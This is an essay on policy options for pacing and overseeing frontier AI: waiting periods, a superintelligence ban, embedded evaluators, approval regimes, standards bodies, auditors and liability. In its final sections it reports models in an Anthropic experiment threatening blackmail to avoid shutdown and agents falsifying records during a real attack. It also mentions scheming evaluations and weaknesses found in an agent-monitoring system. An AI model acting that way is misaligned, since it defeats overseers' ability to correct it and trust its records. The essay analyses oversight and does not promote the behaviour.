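So a 90-day wait could at most bring progress back to METR's original seven-month trend. The effect would be smaller than that, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would probably change the pace very little, but it would give people some time to study the new model before it helps build another.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's security and behaviour first, and it was moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and related work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are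 rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's competitors showed little sign of waiting too, as Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not prevent harm from models that companies are testing or using internally.

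### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also require every American developer to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

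Some of the companies' employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". On this view, better review isn't enough, because nobody should take the risk at all.

Under the House version, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, and the department's head would adjust that threshold every year. Nobody could train or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). A slow set-up would therefore delay the companies rather than expose the public to risk, as with the suspension of dangerous pathogen research. But a government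 that disliked AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by understaffing the department.

The definition of superintelligence is another weakness. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's summary includes systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so lawyers could argue about whether existing models already qualify. For violating the bill, a company could face forced dissolution and an individual up to 20 years in prison.

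Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would realise that it was wrong and stop. The criticism is fair, because a promise to stop gives little assurance if nobody knows what evidence would trigger it.

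### The objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. To address this objection, Amodei proposes slowing China too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

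He hopes to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down alone for a year or two, it would lose its lead unless the restrictions on China worked very well. A delay of a few months would be safer.

Antitrust law poses a more technical problem because it generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models might count as such a restriction, even if they made it for safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. If Congress imposed the same delay on every company, they would not need an agreement, but the slowdown could not begin until Congress acted.

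Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the most popular version of this argument in response to Amodei's second essay, saying that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

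The first complaint is weaker against a waiting period than against most regulation, because the wait would apply only to models near the frontier and give smaller companies time to catch up. The second is harder to dismiss after the secretive suspension of Fable 5. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, but a law would have to specify who could challenge their decisions and how quickly.

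### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step in September was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company can check whether it follows its stated practices, including during training. Banks already have resident examiners of this kind.

Embedding evaluators in a company mainly shortens review time, because they can start before a model is finished and don't have to relearn the company's systems for each review. Setting this up can also be quick. METR, for example, had its access to Anthropic about five weeks after the September essay. Embedding evaluators does not by itself change the revision time or give anyone the power to hold back a model.

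| Placement | Timing | Staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Pilot from 21 July to 11 August | 2 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Announced in September | No published figure | Details still undecided in October | Details still undecided in October |
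| METR at Anthropic | Announced in mid-October | 6 | Company laptops, offices and tools similar to those of internal risk staff | METR decides, but Anthropic can request redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreement on 16 November, for four months | 6 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |

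OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire's researchers will study the models' internal workings, and Apollo will look for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer.

The summer pilot supports the case for this kind of access. The two evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but released only a summary to the public.

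METR got better terms at Anthropic. The company waived any right to block publication, although it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may say publicly what kinds of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removals. Even so, METR's November assessment was heavily redacted.

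People quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, although both companies disputed parts of this account. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. That is a real risk, but information about how a company trained its model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

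In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, but access to employees is not very useful if they think being frank could get them fired.

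The team is also small. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have them than not, and wants their number to grow as models become more capable. Six people can probably investigate only a few important questions well, so the public should not treat their work as approval of everything else the company does.

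### Approval before release

Several months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei argued for a system closer to aircraft certification. In June 2026, he said that legislation moved very slowly compared with AI and that transparency laws were no longer enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for a government agency that could block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Developers would have to submit frontier models for testing.

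Requiring approval before release does not shorten any of the three times, and a new agency would probably take years to set up. The advantage of requiring approval is that a slow review would delay the developer's release instead of exposing the public to an unreviewed system.

The evidence from medicines shows that people can also die because of delays in approval, and AI regulators would have less reliable tests to justify a delay. In its own proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) admits that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline. A company might therefore wait months for an approval that was only weak evidence of its model's safety. Supporters can reply that an unreliable test is still better than none when a mistake could be irreversible, but this argument justifies a long wait only for the most dangerous models.

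Amodei's November principles would extend oversight to earlier stages by requiring companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally. Officials could stop either activity if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. This would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Zvi worries that a company could satisfy such a law with paperwork. He says Anthropic already has one framework for California and another that it takes more seriously. Somebody independent would therefore have to decide whether a risk assessment was good enough.

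### Rules that tighten when a model passes a test

Lawmakers could shorten revision time by deciding in advance what should happen at each level of ability. For example, if a model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, its developer would have to meet stricter security standards, and officials could stop training or release until the developer did. The stricter requirement would take effect when a test showed that the model had this ability, without a new rule. Amodei's fifth principle would put this approach into law.

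It works only if the safeguards are ready by then, and OpenAI's framework still lacked them when Astra reached the "Critical" level. A rule can leave time to prepare them by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. If the dangerous time horizon is D, preparation takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than

D / 2^(L/d)

With a four-month doubling time and six months of preparation, the trigger would be about 35% of the dangerous level. Setting it lower would be safer, because models improve in jumps.

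Nobody knows D for most dangers, and a bad choice could hold back harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Testers can also underestimate a model, as AISI's work on computing limits showed. Still, a capability test measures something closer to the danger than the amount of training computation.

### Using AI to help reviewers

AI tools could relieve the staff shortage Krell describes. They can read far more logs than a small team can, run tests overnight and point people to suspicious behaviour. This would shorten reviews, and reviewers could use better tools as the models improved.

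An AI tool used for review may share the faults of the model it is reviewing. METR and Redwood took this risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face records. Reviewers can reduce the risk by using another company's model and checking some of the work by hand.

The number of records people need to check depends on how rare missed problems must be. If they read n randomly chosen records and find that the tool missed nothing, they can be about 95% confident that it misses something in fewer than 3/n of all records. With 300 records, that limit is 1%. Reading that many is practical for short conversations, but not for records as long as those from the Hugging Face attack. The check also can't reveal problems that both the tool and the human readers miss.

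### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a new body should test frontier models. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea.

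*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal in which developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the proposed oversight body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

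This proposal could shorten all three times. The voluntary stage would not need a law, and Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. The 30-day limit would keep reviews short, and industry money would help pay for specialists and computing power. Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written* quotes his plan for the body to define frontier models by benchmark results and update the thresholds regularly. Technical staff could do this much faster than Congress.

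On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). There seems to be no public sign that the body had started work by early December, so even this quick route may miss its first deadline.

Critics worry about capture, where an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. A body that depended on a few AI companies for its budget would risk losing funding if it displeased them. A board with a majority of independent members would help, and the government could make the companies' fees compulsory so that none could threaten to withhold them. But companies can still gain influence when the regulator has to negotiate its goals with them, as has happened with drug user fees.

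Amodei wants a government agency with legal powers instead. Such an agency would depend less on the companies but be more exposed to politics, as CAISI has been. A private body could offer its staff more stability. Neither design would easily reach Chinese developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to submit to an American review, and that reason is weak for a developer that publishes its weights.

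### Licensed private auditors

The government could also license several private auditors and let them compete. Amodei's second principle allows testing and auditing by authorised third parties as well as by the government. The licensing authority could set general requirements and leave the auditors to improve their methods, which should shorten revision time. Several auditors could also carry out more reviews at once.

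An auditor that depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, could have this incentive because Anthropic pays it directly and its owner, Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that those doing such work should have no other significant business with the laboratory, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

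Supporters of private auditing can answer much of this objection. A regulator could collect audit fees from developers and assign the auditors, so a company could not replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The regulator could also withdraw the licence of an auditor that repeatedly missed serious problems. These rules would go further than the audit requirements in California's vetoed 2024 bill.

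### Relying on existing law and the market

People who oppose AI-specific regulation can point to the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which did not cover the models behind ChatGPT. Early rules may target the wrong things and keep imposing costs long after the mistake is clear. Smaller companies have to pay lawyers to comply, which may keep some of their products from ever reaching customers. The US administration has adopted much of this view.

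General law applies to new technologies as soon as they appear. If a company carelessly causes harm, its victims can sue, and a court can apply the duty of reasonable care to an AI agent without defining frontier AI. Judges can adjust the standard as they learn from each case. Slow adoption could also help if it means most harms arrive gradually.

Companies face some market pressure before anyone goes to court. John Strand, who owns a security company, says that AI models going rogue are a business risk. Amodei says job candidates often choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors become more interested in a practice once a few candidates mention it. These pressures work best when customers and employees can see what a company is doing, and they can rarely see its internal testing.

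Courts mostly act after harm has happened. The reply is that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand. American judges sometimes express reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, in which a company is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. A precaution that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage is worth up to $10 billion to society. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so its owners would gain at most about $1 billion in expected value by taking the precaution. They therefore have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

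The government could require insurance, which would add to the money available for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect companies. But insurers need to estimate how often a loss will happen, and they have little history to go on for catastrophic AI accidents. Victims of smaller incidents may also struggle to prove who harmed them, or even to notice the harm, as with the Medicare breach.

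Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so a company that followed the new rules could still have to pay damages if it was careless. He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Combining liability with regulation seems better than relying on either one, because courts can deal with harms that legislators failed to foresee, while regulators can act before a harm too large for any company to pay for.

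### The factual disagreements

These camps differ in their values, but also in how fast they expect AI to improve. Amodei says progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026 because AI is helping to build AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and how hard self-improving AI will be to control. Those who prefer existing law tend to expect slower change in practice, and the modest results on real research tasks give them some support. If AI's ability to do work reliably keeps improving slowly even as benchmark scores rise, courts and ordinary legislation will have more time than Amodei thinks. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic suggests faster improvement, at least on well-defined tasks.

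It is also unclear whether anyone could verify a slowdown. Large training runs need so many chips that a government could probably detect them in its own country. Checking that a company is not using its newest model for research is harder, because the same chips can also serve customers or run safety tests. Embedded evaluators could examine the records, but agents can falsify them, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. Rival countries are unlikely to give each other this kind of access, and Amodei himself treats verification as a serious challenge for a global agreement.

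The dispute over tests matters just as much, since most of the proposals depend on them. Studies of "scheming" test whether a model will secretly act against people's wishes. In 2025, AISI criticised many of these studies, saying they often lacked control conditions and relied on anecdotes, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, models threatened to blackmail a fictional user to avoid a shutdown, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended such demonstrations as a way to show people what the risks look like.

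Since then, agents have attacked real organisations without researchers trying to provoke them, so it is much harder to argue that dangerous behaviour occurs only in contrived tests. But these attacks do not show that a good test result means a model is safe, or that a bad one predicts a particular accident. To find out, evaluators could record their predictions from each model's test results before its release and compare them with its later incidents. The teams now working at Anthropic and OpenAI may have enough access to start.
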